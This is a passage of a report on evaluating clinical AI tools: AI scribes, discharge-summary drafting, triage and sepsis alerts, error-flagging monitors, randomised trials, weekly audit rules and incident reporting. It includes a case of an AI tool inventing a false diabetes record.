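**Sampling by risk** directs careful reading to the drafts most likely to be wrong, such as those from visits with an interpreter or several people in the room. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 drafts, 40 of them faulty, and staff have time to read 200 carefully and give the rest a quick look. Careful reading catches 90% of errors and a quick look catches 30%. If the hospital picks the 200 at random, they contain about 8 of the faulty drafts, and staff catch about 17 errors overall. If it picks them by risk and they contain 20 of the faulty drafts, staff catch 24. The gain depends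 on how well the risk rule identifies faulty drafts, which a hospital can test on old drafts before relying on the rule.

**AI monitors** check a document and point the reviewer to possible errors. They come closest to having trial evidence. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that randomised groups instead of individuals, in which AI advised clinicians and raised a red alert for serious concerns. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations. The odds that a clinician recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Because the AI commented on clinicians' own work, the trial did not test whether a monitor helps people find errors in drafts that another AI has written.

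Monitors could even do harm if reviewers stop reading whatever the monitor hasn't flagged. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of errors, and the reviewer corrects 90% of those it flags. With the detection rates from the paediatric trial, the shares of errors missed would be:

| Type of error | Reviewer alone | Monitor, and the reviewer still reads everything | Monitor, and the reviewer reads only the flags |
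|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 18% | 12% | 28% |
| Wrong abbreviation | 73% | 23% | 28% |

The monitor greatly improves detection of abbreviation errors, whether or not the reviewer relies on it. People already catch unsupported additions fairly well, and they catch fewer if they rely on the monitor. A hospital should therefore test the reviewer and the monitor together, and include errors that the monitor misses.

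Developers can prevent some errors without relying on reviewers. For example, they could stop the model from expanding abbreviations, or let it expand only those with a single meaning on a hospital-approved list. This would probably prevent more wrong expansions than any amount of training for doctors, and testers could confirm it in an afternoon.

### Whether human review is mostly symbolic

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, says current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to use each AI recommendation safely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a Viewpoint published in *The Lancet* on 6 June 2026. They write that human oversight serves "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", in a summary reproduced by Pakenham-Walsh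 (2026).

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that AI can spread existing inequities on a very large scale. They also argue that a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, may miss harms to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, and that clinicians lack the time and institutional support to question the software's output. They propose giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and use the tools.

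A nurse who checks a triage tool's ratings one patient at a time can't see that the tool misses three times as many emergencies among patients with an interpreter, even if she judges each case well. Someone has to count the results by group to find that, and more careful review of individual cases would not help much.

Clinicians do catch individual errors, so "symbolic" is too strong a word for their review. In the paediatric trial, they removed 82% of the unsupported additions during ordinary work, and the doctors in Kyoto turned the weakest documents into the best. Clinicians also reject a lot of AI text. In a nine-week pilot at a Dutch academic hospital, 25 clinicians generated 379 discharge summaries (Nadalini, 2026). They copied AI text in 58.5% of admissions, but identifiable AI content remained in only 29.1% of the final letters. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through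 patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every AI reply to patients before sending it. Clinicians therefore take an active part in review, though many of their edits may only have changed the style.

An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone at a task, adding a physician tends to make the outcome worse, Medical Economics reports. The essay cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, in which the effect of combining people with AI depended on which did better alone. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs human judgement and intuition, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

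The essay's argument is strongest for tasks where the AI and the physician have the same information, such as reading a scan. It is weaker for consultation notes, because the GP may know things the audio didn't capture, such as that the patient pointed to the left knee while saying "right". Even a better scribe would lack that information. However, the completeness scores from South Korea suggest that doctors who edit good drafts should be more cautious about deleting material.

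Clinicians seem to catch invented statements fairly well when reviewing a document about a patient they have just seen. They are bad at catching plausible small errors, and they hardly ever catch patterns across many patients. A hazard log that lists "the clinician will check" should therefore state which errors the check is meant to catch and use a measured detection rate for each.

### What reviewers need

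According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen say in *npj Digital Medicine* that effective oversight requires clinicians to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Van de Sande and his colleagues want organisations to build in these conditions from when they buy a tool until they retire it.

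Enough time to review is the easiest condition to check and probably the one hospitals most often neglect. The FDA already treats a lack of time as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions as a device. For notes and letters, a hospital could measure how long doctors keep a draft open before they sign it, which would identify cases such as a two-page summary signed after eleven seconds, too quickly for anyone to have read it.

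Reviewers also need the source and a list of the tool's usual mistakes. A doctor who knows that her colleagues miss most wrong abbreviations can look for those first. The list needs updating whenever the model changes.

Authority means that a doctor can reject a draft, or stop using the tool for certain patients, without being worse off for it. Suppose a clinic adds two patients to every session because the AI scribe is supposed to save time. A doctor who rejects three bad drafts then finishes late, so she will soon learn to accept them, even though she is still formally allowed to reject them.

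All of these conditions can be in place while reviewers still miss most errors, so hospitals also need to measure detection. To estimate a detection rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 62 planted errors of one type:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.1^2} \approx 62$$

A department of 20 doctors could reach that number with about three planted errors each. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger because some doctors are more careful than others. Three errors are also far too few to judge any one doctor.

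The hospital can then work out whether the rate is good enough. If it accepts errors in at most 0.5% of final documents and 4% of drafts are faulty, reviewers must catch at least

$$1 - \frac{0.5\%}{4\%} = 87.5\%$$

The clinicians in the paediatric trial fell a little short of this detection rate for unsupported additions and far short for abbreviations. They caught 27% of abbreviation errors, and at that rate no more than about 0.7% of drafts could be allowed to contain one. Asking doctors to read more carefully is unlikely to close a gap of 60 percentage points, so a hospital in that position has to get better drafts, block the error in software or not use the tool for those documents.

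## Trials in live care

A hospital can estimate how many faulty documents get through if it knows how often its AI drafts are wrong and how many errors its reviewers catch, but it still won't know what happens to the patients. A trial in live care tests the tool together with the people using it, on ordinary working days, and can measure outcomes such as missed emergencies and deaths.

### Why trials rarely detect harm

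A randomised trial assigns the tool at random, so the groups should be alike in other respects. In a stepped trial, everyone eventually gets the tool in a random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. A before-and-after study compares the same clinic before and after the tool arrives, so its estimate of the tool's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

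A before-and-after study can greatly overstate the effect of an AI tool because it has no control group. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), doctors using an AI scribe called Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, but doctors without a scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds over the same period, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. A before-and-after study would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla.

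Even a randomised trial can easily miss rare harm. Suppose a mistake in the record seriously harms one patient in every 1,000 visits, and researchers want to know whether a scribe doubles that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance, the number of visits needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

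With $p_1 = 0.1\%$ and $p_2 = 0.2\%$, that is about 23,500 visits per group. The UCLA trial had roughly that many in each scribe group, but its doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of them. If harm doubled in those visits alone, the group's overall rate would rise from 0.10% to 0.13%, and detecting that would take about 200,000 visits per group. The number needed is even higher because visits to the same doctor tend to resemble each other.

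Researchers would also have to find harm that appears months after a GP signs a note and in a different part of the health service, as the bleed did in the woman with the false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. A two-month trial of scribes in GP practices would probably have recorded her visit as a success.

### Time and burnout with ambient scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports the full UCLA results. Researchers randomised 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of writing notes, from November 2024 to January 2025. Time per note fell 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group, but DAX made no clear difference. The Nabla result amounts to 23 seconds a note, or about 8 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. Doctors who were offered a scribe did not use it in many visits,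 so the trial measures the effect of offering one. The effect in visits where they used it may be larger.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a stepped trial of another product, Abridge, at the University of Wisconsin. The trial gave the scribe to 66 clinicians in three waves. With it, they spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day, a bigger reduction than at UCLA. They had volunteered and typically used the scribe for 71% of their notes, which may explain much of the difference.

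The effect on work outside normal hours is less certain. The Wisconsin clinicians seemed to do less of it, but the raw data contained some implausible values. When the researchers removed the top 3% of observations, the estimated reduction was 11 minutes a day and no longer statistically significant. Healthcare Innovation's *Ambient Study First Example of Providence’s Randomized Trials in Applied Informatics* reports that clinicians in a randomised trial at Providence, a US health system, saved 2.5 hours of after-hours documentation a week. That is above the top of the range consistent with the Wisconsin data, about 1.9 hours over a five-day week.

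Clinicians tend to report larger time savings than computer logs record. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, most doctors said they saved hours each week outside clinic. The logs recorded 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, and only among the heavier users. The largest comparison, which was not randomised, found a similar saving. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, including 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes. According to the review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, after accounting for the change among other clinicians.

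Burnout improved in most of these studies. At UCLA, scores on a 40-point scale improved by almost three points with either scribe. In Wisconsin, Consultant360 reports, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, but professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, did not improve significantly. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study of 263 clinicians, found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but it had no control group.

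Everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, so expecting it to help may account for some of the improvement. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review with 13 studies of scribes, rates the certainty of the evidence as limited. Its pooled results are consistent with no reduction in burnout at a new hospital. Still, it seems unlikely that doctors at several institutions all imagined the relief. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers in the five-site study, said that the time savings were too modest to fully explain the relief, according to Mass General Brigham. The benefit may come from being able to look at the patient instead of typing.

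In a trial at Duke University, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026, *Comparing ambient scribes*) had 160 clinicians try two scribes in random order. One product saved about three more minutes a day than the other and satisfied its users more, but burnout scores were much the same. Because all the clinicians used a scribe in both periods, the trial is more useful for choosing between the products than for judging what either adds to ordinary note-taking.

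### What the scribe trials say about safety

The UCLA trial, whose doctors used a scribe in about 15,000 visits, recorded one mild adverse event. That count may be too low, because it includes only events that somebody noticed, connected to the note and reported. The same doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". UCLA Health lists omissions and wrong pronouns as the most common errors. A wrong pronoun is often trivial, but it can lead a reader to think that a patient has an illness her brother has.

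None of the Wisconsin trial's two main and ten secondary outcomes measured patient harm. The researchers checked the quality of 7,966 notes, apparently with an AI judge, and the notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Even with averages this high, a small number of notes could be dangerous. English was the preferred language in 98.1% of visits at the start of the trial, so the results provide almost no evidence about interpreted consultations, where British GPs thought the risk was among the highest.

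There is less evidence from emergency departments. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison of Abridge with human scribes over 710 visits. The notes were about equally good for adults, but Abridge's were worse for children, and doctors spent more time in the notes section when using it. In a crossover trial with 18 emergency physicians, DAX notes scored slightly higher than Abridge notes for quality. A trial of that size can detect a difference in average quality, but it is far too small to find rare fatal errors.

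In their editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call the safety of scribes an urgent unanswered question. They also worry about the effect on doctors' thinking, because writing a note is partly how a doctor works out what is wrong. When one hospital used AI to draft assessments before anaesthesia, experts judged that about one draft in six had a negative effect on clinical decisions. But exhausted doctors make mistakes too. A scribe that adds a few errors to the notes but leaves doctors less tired could make care safer overall, and these trials can't rule that out either.

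Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should follow errors as they spread through the record after the doctor signs the draft. This would clearly be better than asking doctors how accurate the drafts seem. In a trial, researchers could, for example, phone a random sample of patients six months later to check their problem lists.

Hospitals may use the time scribes save for extra appointments. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that scribe users in the five-site study saw about half an additional patient a week. An evaluation in London found a much larger change, with A&E staff at St George's Hospital seeing 13.4% more patients per shift, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits*. Those patients presumably waited less. But a doctor who sees more patients has less time to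 read each draft, so a busier hospital can't assume that the error rates from slower clinics still apply.

### Hospital summaries at Stanford

In a Stanford pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries, published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026, Grolleau and colleagues asked doctors directly about harm. For ten weeks, software built on Gemini 2.5 Pro ran overnight, drafting a summary of each patient's stay and emailing it to the doctor in charge, who could use, edit or ignore it. The unit had 11 such doctors. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the final summary contained AI text for 57% of 384 discharges.

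Doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. They rated the harm that each draft could have done if nobody had edited it:

- 88 had no potential for harm.
- One was likely to cause moderate harm.
- None was likely to cause severe harm or death.

With only 100 ratings, the true share of draft summaries likely to cause severe harm could be as high as about 3%. A bigger problem is that doctors rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use (7%). If doctors ignored some drafts because of poor quality, the ratings leave out many of the worst ones. A better design would have picked 100 drafts at random and asked for a rating of each. The ratings also came from the doctors who were using the tool, and nobody checked whether patients came to harm after they left.

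Missing information was the most common fault in the pilot. Some events were missing because they happened after the software had written its draft, and some laboratory and pathology results were missing because they were stored outside the notes it read. A hospital can fix both problems without a better language model by producing the draft later in the day and giving the software access to the results.

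Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale, but the pilot had no control group. Time savings were small and could have been due to chance. The researchers warn that the relief could disappear if managers respond by giving doctors more patients. The closest randomised evidence from live care is the small trial in a children's emergency department.

### Triage in live care

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the few randomised trials of whether AI reduces missed emergencies. Software monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen, and when it detected a possible cardiac arrest, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% of 336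 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, so the alert may still be useful. It also covered only calls that the software had flagged, so it couldn't measure what happened when the software missed an arrest and the dispatcher was reassured by the lack of an alert. But the result suggests that a triage tool shouldn't be judged by its accuracy on recordings, because an alert adds little if the dispatcher has already recognised the emergency.

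Most prospective evidence from emergency departments comes from before-and-after studies. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) studied three American departments that gave triage nurses an AI recommendation. After the change, nurses were better at identifying patients who went on to need critical care, and patients reached a treatment area sooner. Measuring both outcomes matters because a department could shorten waits by rating more people as non-urgent. The study had no randomised comparison, so changes in staffing or patient mix could account for part of the improvement.

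Sepsis alerts have been linked to fewer deaths, but the link is hard to interpret. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) reports on 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours than among those whose alert was not.

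A quick response may have saved lives, since early antibiotics help in sepsis. But clinicians also respond faster on well-staffed wards and to patients whose illness is obvious, and the adjustment can't remove all such differences. Randomising wards to have the alert or not would have avoided the problem. The senior researcher also founded the company that sells the system.

Published results on online triage in general practice are mainly about waiting times. At Groves Medical Centre in England, the wait for a bookable appointment fell from 11 days to 3 after the practice introduced Rapid Health's Smart Triage, according to an evaluation by the consultancy Unity Insights. The shorter wait benefits patients and could prevent harm from delay. But like the Sussex practice's shorter phone queues, it doesn't show whether the tool misses emergencies. To find out, evaluators would have to link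 each triage decision to the patient's outcomes over the following days, including A&E visits and deaths.

### Advice during routine visits in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an AI tool, AI Consult, at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The tool checked the clinician's record during the visit and alerted the clinician only when it found a possible mistake. The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without access to it. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI.

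OpenAI supplied the language model, and its employees helped run the study and write the paper, so the company had an interest in a good result. Using independent reviewers reduces that concern. Documentation is a harder problem, because the reviewers judged written records and the tool also prompted clinicians to document more. If clinicians in both groups examined a child's ears but recorded it only when the tool prompted them, the AI group would appear to have made fewer errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

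The primary care trial of AI advice with red alerts, which randomised groups instead of individuals, supports the Penda finding. But it too relied on experts' judgements of the clinicians' decisions. These are more closely tied to patients' health than note quality is, but they don't measure whether patients recovered.

### Follow-up, appointments and messages

Few trials have tested AI in care coordination. None seems to have measured how a language-model agent that handles referrals or discharges affects completed follow-up or readmission.

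The nearest evidence comes from simpler software. In *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders for At-Risk Patients* (2023), Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues used a model to predict which patients would miss appointments at MetroHealth in Cleveland. They randomised high-risk patients to receive either the usual automatic reminders alone or those reminders plus a phone call from staff. In the group assigned a call, 33% missed their appointment, compared with 36% in the other group. The benefit was modest and came entirely from calls made by people. It is uncertain whether an AI caller would do as well.

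Trials of AI-drafted replies to patients have mostly measured staff time. Hu and colleagues describe one in which 25 doctors got the drafts immediately, 27 got them later and 70 served as a further comparison group. Doctors with drafts spent longer reading, spent no less time replying and sent longer replies. In a larger pilot without randomisation, time did not change either, but staff reported a lighter task load. Neither study shows whether patients followed the advice or whether urgent messages were answered faster.

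This lack of evidence is surprising because a coordination trial could be small. Suppose 80% of patients who need a follow-up scan currently get one on time, and a hospital hopes an agent will raise that to 90%. By the formula above, the trial would need only about 200 patients in each group. Missed follow-up is common enough to count directly, and the scheduling system already records when each scan took place. Detecting a reduction in deaths from late cancer diagnoses would take far more patients, but a completed scan is a reasonable substitute measure when a clinician has already decided that the patient needs it.

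### The trials side by side

| Study | Design | What the researchers measured | Result | Was patient harm an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, scribes | Randomised, 238 doctors | Time per note, burnout, reported inaccuracies | 9.5% less time with Nabla, no clear change with DAX; burnout scores improved | Only as reported events: one, mild |
| Afshar and Baumann, scribe | Stepped, 66 clinicians | Burnout, fulfilment, time | About 20 minutes a day less on notes; less exhaustion | No |
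| Chowdhury and colleagues, scribes | Randomised crossover, 160 clinicians | Satisfaction, burnout, time | One product about 3 minutes a day faster | No |
| Grolleau and colleagues, hospital summaries | One group, 384 discharges | Use, errors, potential harm, burnout | 57% used; 1 of 100 rated drafts likely to cause moderate harm | Potential harm only |
| Blomberg and colleagues, emergency calls | Randomised, 654 confirmed arrests | Recognition of cardiac arrest | 93.1% with alerts, 90.5% without; not significant | Missed arrests |
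| Taylor and colleagues, emergency triage | Before-and-after, three departments | Identification of critical illness, waits | Both improved | Indirectly, through missed critical illness |
| Adams and colleagues, sepsis alerts | Prospective, not randomised, 6,877 patients analysed | Death in hospital | 3.3 points lower when staff confirmed the alert quickly | Yes, deaths |
| Korom and colleagues, advice in clinics | Clinicians with and without AI, 39,849 visits | Errors found by independent doctors | 16% fewer in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment | Mainly errors; patients also reported recovery |
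| Tarabichi and colleagues, appointments | Randomised | Missed appointments | 33% with a call, 36% without | No |
| Draft replies, described by Hu and colleagues | Randomised waiting list, 52 doctors, plus 70 for comparison | Reading and reply time, length | More reading time, no faster replies | No |

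## Monitoring, incident reports and staff accounts after deployment

A hospital where clinicians sign 1,000 AI-drafted notes a day produces more of them in a month than the doctors in the UCLA trial did in the whole study, so it can look for errors too rare for a trial to detect. It can also look for drift, a shift in performance over time as patients, practice or the software change. An AI scribe that worked well in summer may do worse in winter, when more patients cough as they speak, or after the supplier switches to a new language model.

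### What a hospital can count

To audit a note drafted by an AI scribe, staff need the recording of the visit, the unedited draft and the signed note. Suppose auditors check 200 visits and find a serious error in 8 drafts, 4 of which the doctors corrected before signing. Then 4% of the drafts had a serious error, the doctors caught half of these, and 2% of the signed notes are still wrong. If the error rate in signed notes later rises, staff can compare the draft error rate and the share of errors caught to see whether the scribe got worse or the doctors became less careful. The hospital can only do this if it saves each draft before the doctor edits it and keeps the recordings of the visits it samples.

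To check triage, staff can look for patients whom the tool rated non-urgent but who needed emergency care or died within the next three days. A clinician then has to read those cases, because some patients get worse after a correct rating. Staff will miss patients who went to another hospital unless the two hospitals share data.

Staff can check whether every follow-up test recommended in a scan report took place by its due date. They should identify these tests from the scan reports rather than the agent's list of open tasks, because a task that the agent wrongly closed would no longer be on that list.

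A practice that uses an AI agent to handle patients' requests has to count the requests that come in and follow each one to an outcome. The South West Clinical Senate (2026), an NHS advisory body, collected complaints about AI receptionists on WhatsApp that lost or closed patients' requests, and about systems that altered requests for medication. One patient arrived for an appointment and found no record of the booking. A practice would miss all of these failures if it counted only the appointments its agent made.

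### Why edits are a poor measure of safety

Software can easily count edits by comparing the draft with the signed note, without anyone listening to a recording. But the count doesn't measure how important each edit is. A doctor who dislikes the scribe's style may rewrite thirty words without correcting anything, while another may prevent an overdose by deleting one character to change "50 mg" to "5 mg".

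A falling count is just as ambiguous, since it can come from better drafts or from less careful reading.

The edit count is still useful as an early warning. If edits double in one clinic the day after a software update, something has probably changed, and auditors should start with that clinic's recordings.

### A rule for the weekly audit

Suppose 2% of signed notes normally contain a serious error, and the hospital audits 200 randomly chosen notes each week. It should find 4 such notes in an average week, but chance alone will produce anything from 1 to 8 in about 96% of weeks. If the hospital investigated whenever it found 5 or more, it would investigate in more than a third of weeks even if the error rate had not risen, and staff would soon stop taking the results seriously.

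A trigger of 10 errors avoids this. If the true rate is still 2%, the chance of finding 10 or more is

$$P(X \ge 10) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.02^{k}\, 0.98^{200-k} \approx 0.7\%$$

That amounts to one false alarm every two and a half years, so a week with 10 errors deserves an investigation.

The rule is much weaker at detecting a moderate rise. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the hospital would find an average of 8 errors a week, which is below the trigger of 10. It would find 10 or more in only 28% of weeks, so it would take three or four weeks on average to notice the rise. At 5,000 notes a week, the doubling would add 100 faulty notes a week during that time.

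Smaller samples can hide a doubling almost completely:

| Notes audited | Errors expected at 2% | Trigger | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubling to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 200 | 4 | 10 | 0.7% | 28% |
| 800 | 16 | 27 | 0.7% | 84% |

A hospital that can check only 200 notes a week can match the last row by combining four weeks of results. It makes sense to use both rules, because the weekly trigger will almost certainly catch a sudden jump to 10% and the four-week total will usually catch a doubling.

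The overall error rate will not reveal a problem confined to a small group. If 5% of notes come from visits with an interpreter and the error rate in those visits doubles from 2% to 4%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%. The hospital needs a separate sample of notes from those visits.

It also has to decide in advance what happens when a trigger is reached. Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates the safety of medical technology, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should settle who has authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) says that someone must be able to override the tool at once, someone must be able to suspend it across a unit, and someone must decide when it is safe to switch back on. If the only person who can switch off the scribe is on holiday when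 the audit finds 14 errors, the audit achieves little because nobody else can act on it.

### Testing each update

A weekly audit finds a bad update only after doctors have started using it. The hospital can find many problems earlier by keeping a fixed set of recordings and running both the old and new versions on it.

Suppose the old and new versions process the same 300 recordings, and the old version makes a serious error on 10 and the new version on 19. The hospital can compare the two results for each recording. Say the new version got 12 wrong that the old one got right, and got 3 right that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. If they had processed different recordings, the difference between 10 and 19 errors could fairly easily be chance. Staff can also read the 12 new failures, and may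 find that most involve the same problem, such as a missing dose.

The hospital should repeat the test every month or so, even if the supplier has announced no update, because the company that makes the underlying language model may have changed the model. It should also add new recordings from time to time, because an AI scribe can pass an old test set but fail on patients from a clinic that opened last year.

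It is hard to tell how many hospitals monitor AI after deployment. ASTP found that most hospitals divide responsibility for evaluating predictive AI, but a hospital can do that without auditing its AI. The American Hospital Association (2026) is asking hospitals about their adoption and use of AI again in this year's IT survey. A hospital that ran one test before launch and one that audits 200 notes a week would both answer "yes" even to a direct question about whether they check for accuracy or bias.

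### ECRI's reporting network

Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to audit. ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 it added a route for errors involving AI. Clinicians and hospitals can report a wrong output or unsafe behaviour even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI says its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, providers and regulators.

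ECRI expanded the network because no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs, or how often those outputs reach patients. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

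The survey is small, and people who have seen an AI error may be more likely to answer it. The 35% figure is still striking because finding such errors is part of the respondents' job.

According to Schabacker, the network had begun to receive reports about AI by 18 November, but ECRI doesn't seem to have published any findings from them yet. He also said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use, but he gave no timetable and named no hospitals. The contract concerns devices, so it may not cover scribes and booking agents that fall outside device law.

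On 7 October AHRQ (2026), the US agency for research on health-care quality, announced a prize competition called the "Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative". TechTarget's *AHRQ launches $8M health AI competition* reports that $5.35 million will go to an AI method for gathering and analysing clinical evidence, and $2.1 million to apps that use the agency's existing databases on cost, use and quality of care. (These amounts add up to $0.5 million less than the $7.95 million total TechTarget gives.) Some of the apps may help hospitals plan how to monitor their AI tools, but neither part of the competition, as described, collects reports of AI errors.

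### Device reports and the missing denominator

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret the reports in the FDA's large database on medical devices. It investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about the device, one of them about an injury, in the about three years it was on the market without AI. After the maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters. Those reports say at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

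That is roughly nine times as many reports a year, but the number of reports per operation would not have changed if surgeons were also using the system nine times as often. The reports are unconfirmed and may be incomplete, and the FDA does not intend them to establish causes. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, said they show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

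Recalls are firmer evidence, because a recall means the company or the regulator has accepted that there is a problem. Reuters cites a study that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. That is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Scribes that don't count as devices would not appear in these figures.

Reports also leave out most errors. For AI-written notes, the number of reports depends on four things:

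$$\text{reports} = \text{notes} \times \text{share with an error} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share reported}$$

If an AI scribe writes 40,000 notes for a hospital and 2% contain errors, 800 notes are faulty. If staff notice a tenth of the errors and report half of what they notice, the hospital receives 40 reports. If training then helps staff notice twice as many errors, the hospital will receive 80 reports, and managers may think the scribe has become more dangerous even though patients are safer.

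The reporting share of one half is realistic, since data from the US health department's Inspector General show that about half of patient safety events go unreported, according to TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). ECRI blames complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff don't feel safe raising concerns. The share reported may well be lower for AI errors, because a nurse can see that a patient has fallen but can't easily tell that a diagnosis in the record is false.

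### The false diabetes record

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. The next day, at a routine blood test, a nurse questioned the diabetes diagnosis and they looked at his record together. Nolan (2025) examined the records for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The false diagnosis came from a summary labelled as the work of Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that suggests codes and summaries for documents arriving at GP practices.

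The summary appeared around the time the patient had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain, breathlessness and probable angina. It also listed type 2 diabetes and medicines with doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, said that the employee handling the summary spotted the mistake but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. He called it a one-off human error and said that a person must review every document before the practice files it. Anima Health did not respond to Fortune's questions, so the supplier has not explained what Annie did. Nolan's review of the records confirms the entry's contents, but Noble is the only source for how it came to be saved.

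If Noble is right, the human reviewer caught the error and the failure came one step later. An experiment on reviewers would have counted this as a success. In a count of edits, the draft would have appeared as accepted without changes, just as a perfect draft would. Comparing the saved entry with the hospital's letter would have exposed the problem immediately, as would a simple program that checked the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals.

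The practice could also test the "one-off" claim by searching its records for other patients of "Health Hospital", and Anima could ask its other customers to do the same. Nolan's article doesn't mention any such search.

Searches of this kind are routine after ordinary software faults. Digital Health News' *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors*, which does not mention AI, reports that staff using an invitation system selected the wrong vaccination codes. Some patients' records then showed vaccines they had never received, so those patients would not have been invited again. NHS practices had to review the records and re-invite patients where necessary. The health secretary said there was no evidence of harm so far. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, describe a 2018 fault in the document system Docman that led to manual reviews of thousands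 of documents, and warn that it may have caused undetected harm.

A wrong code is fairly easy to search for because it is the same in every record. A language model may add a false entry of angina to one patient's record and leave an allergy out of another's, and no single search would find both errors. Staff would have to check each entry against its source, which is impossible for consultations if the recordings are gone.

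### Nurses' accounts and the AI Now report

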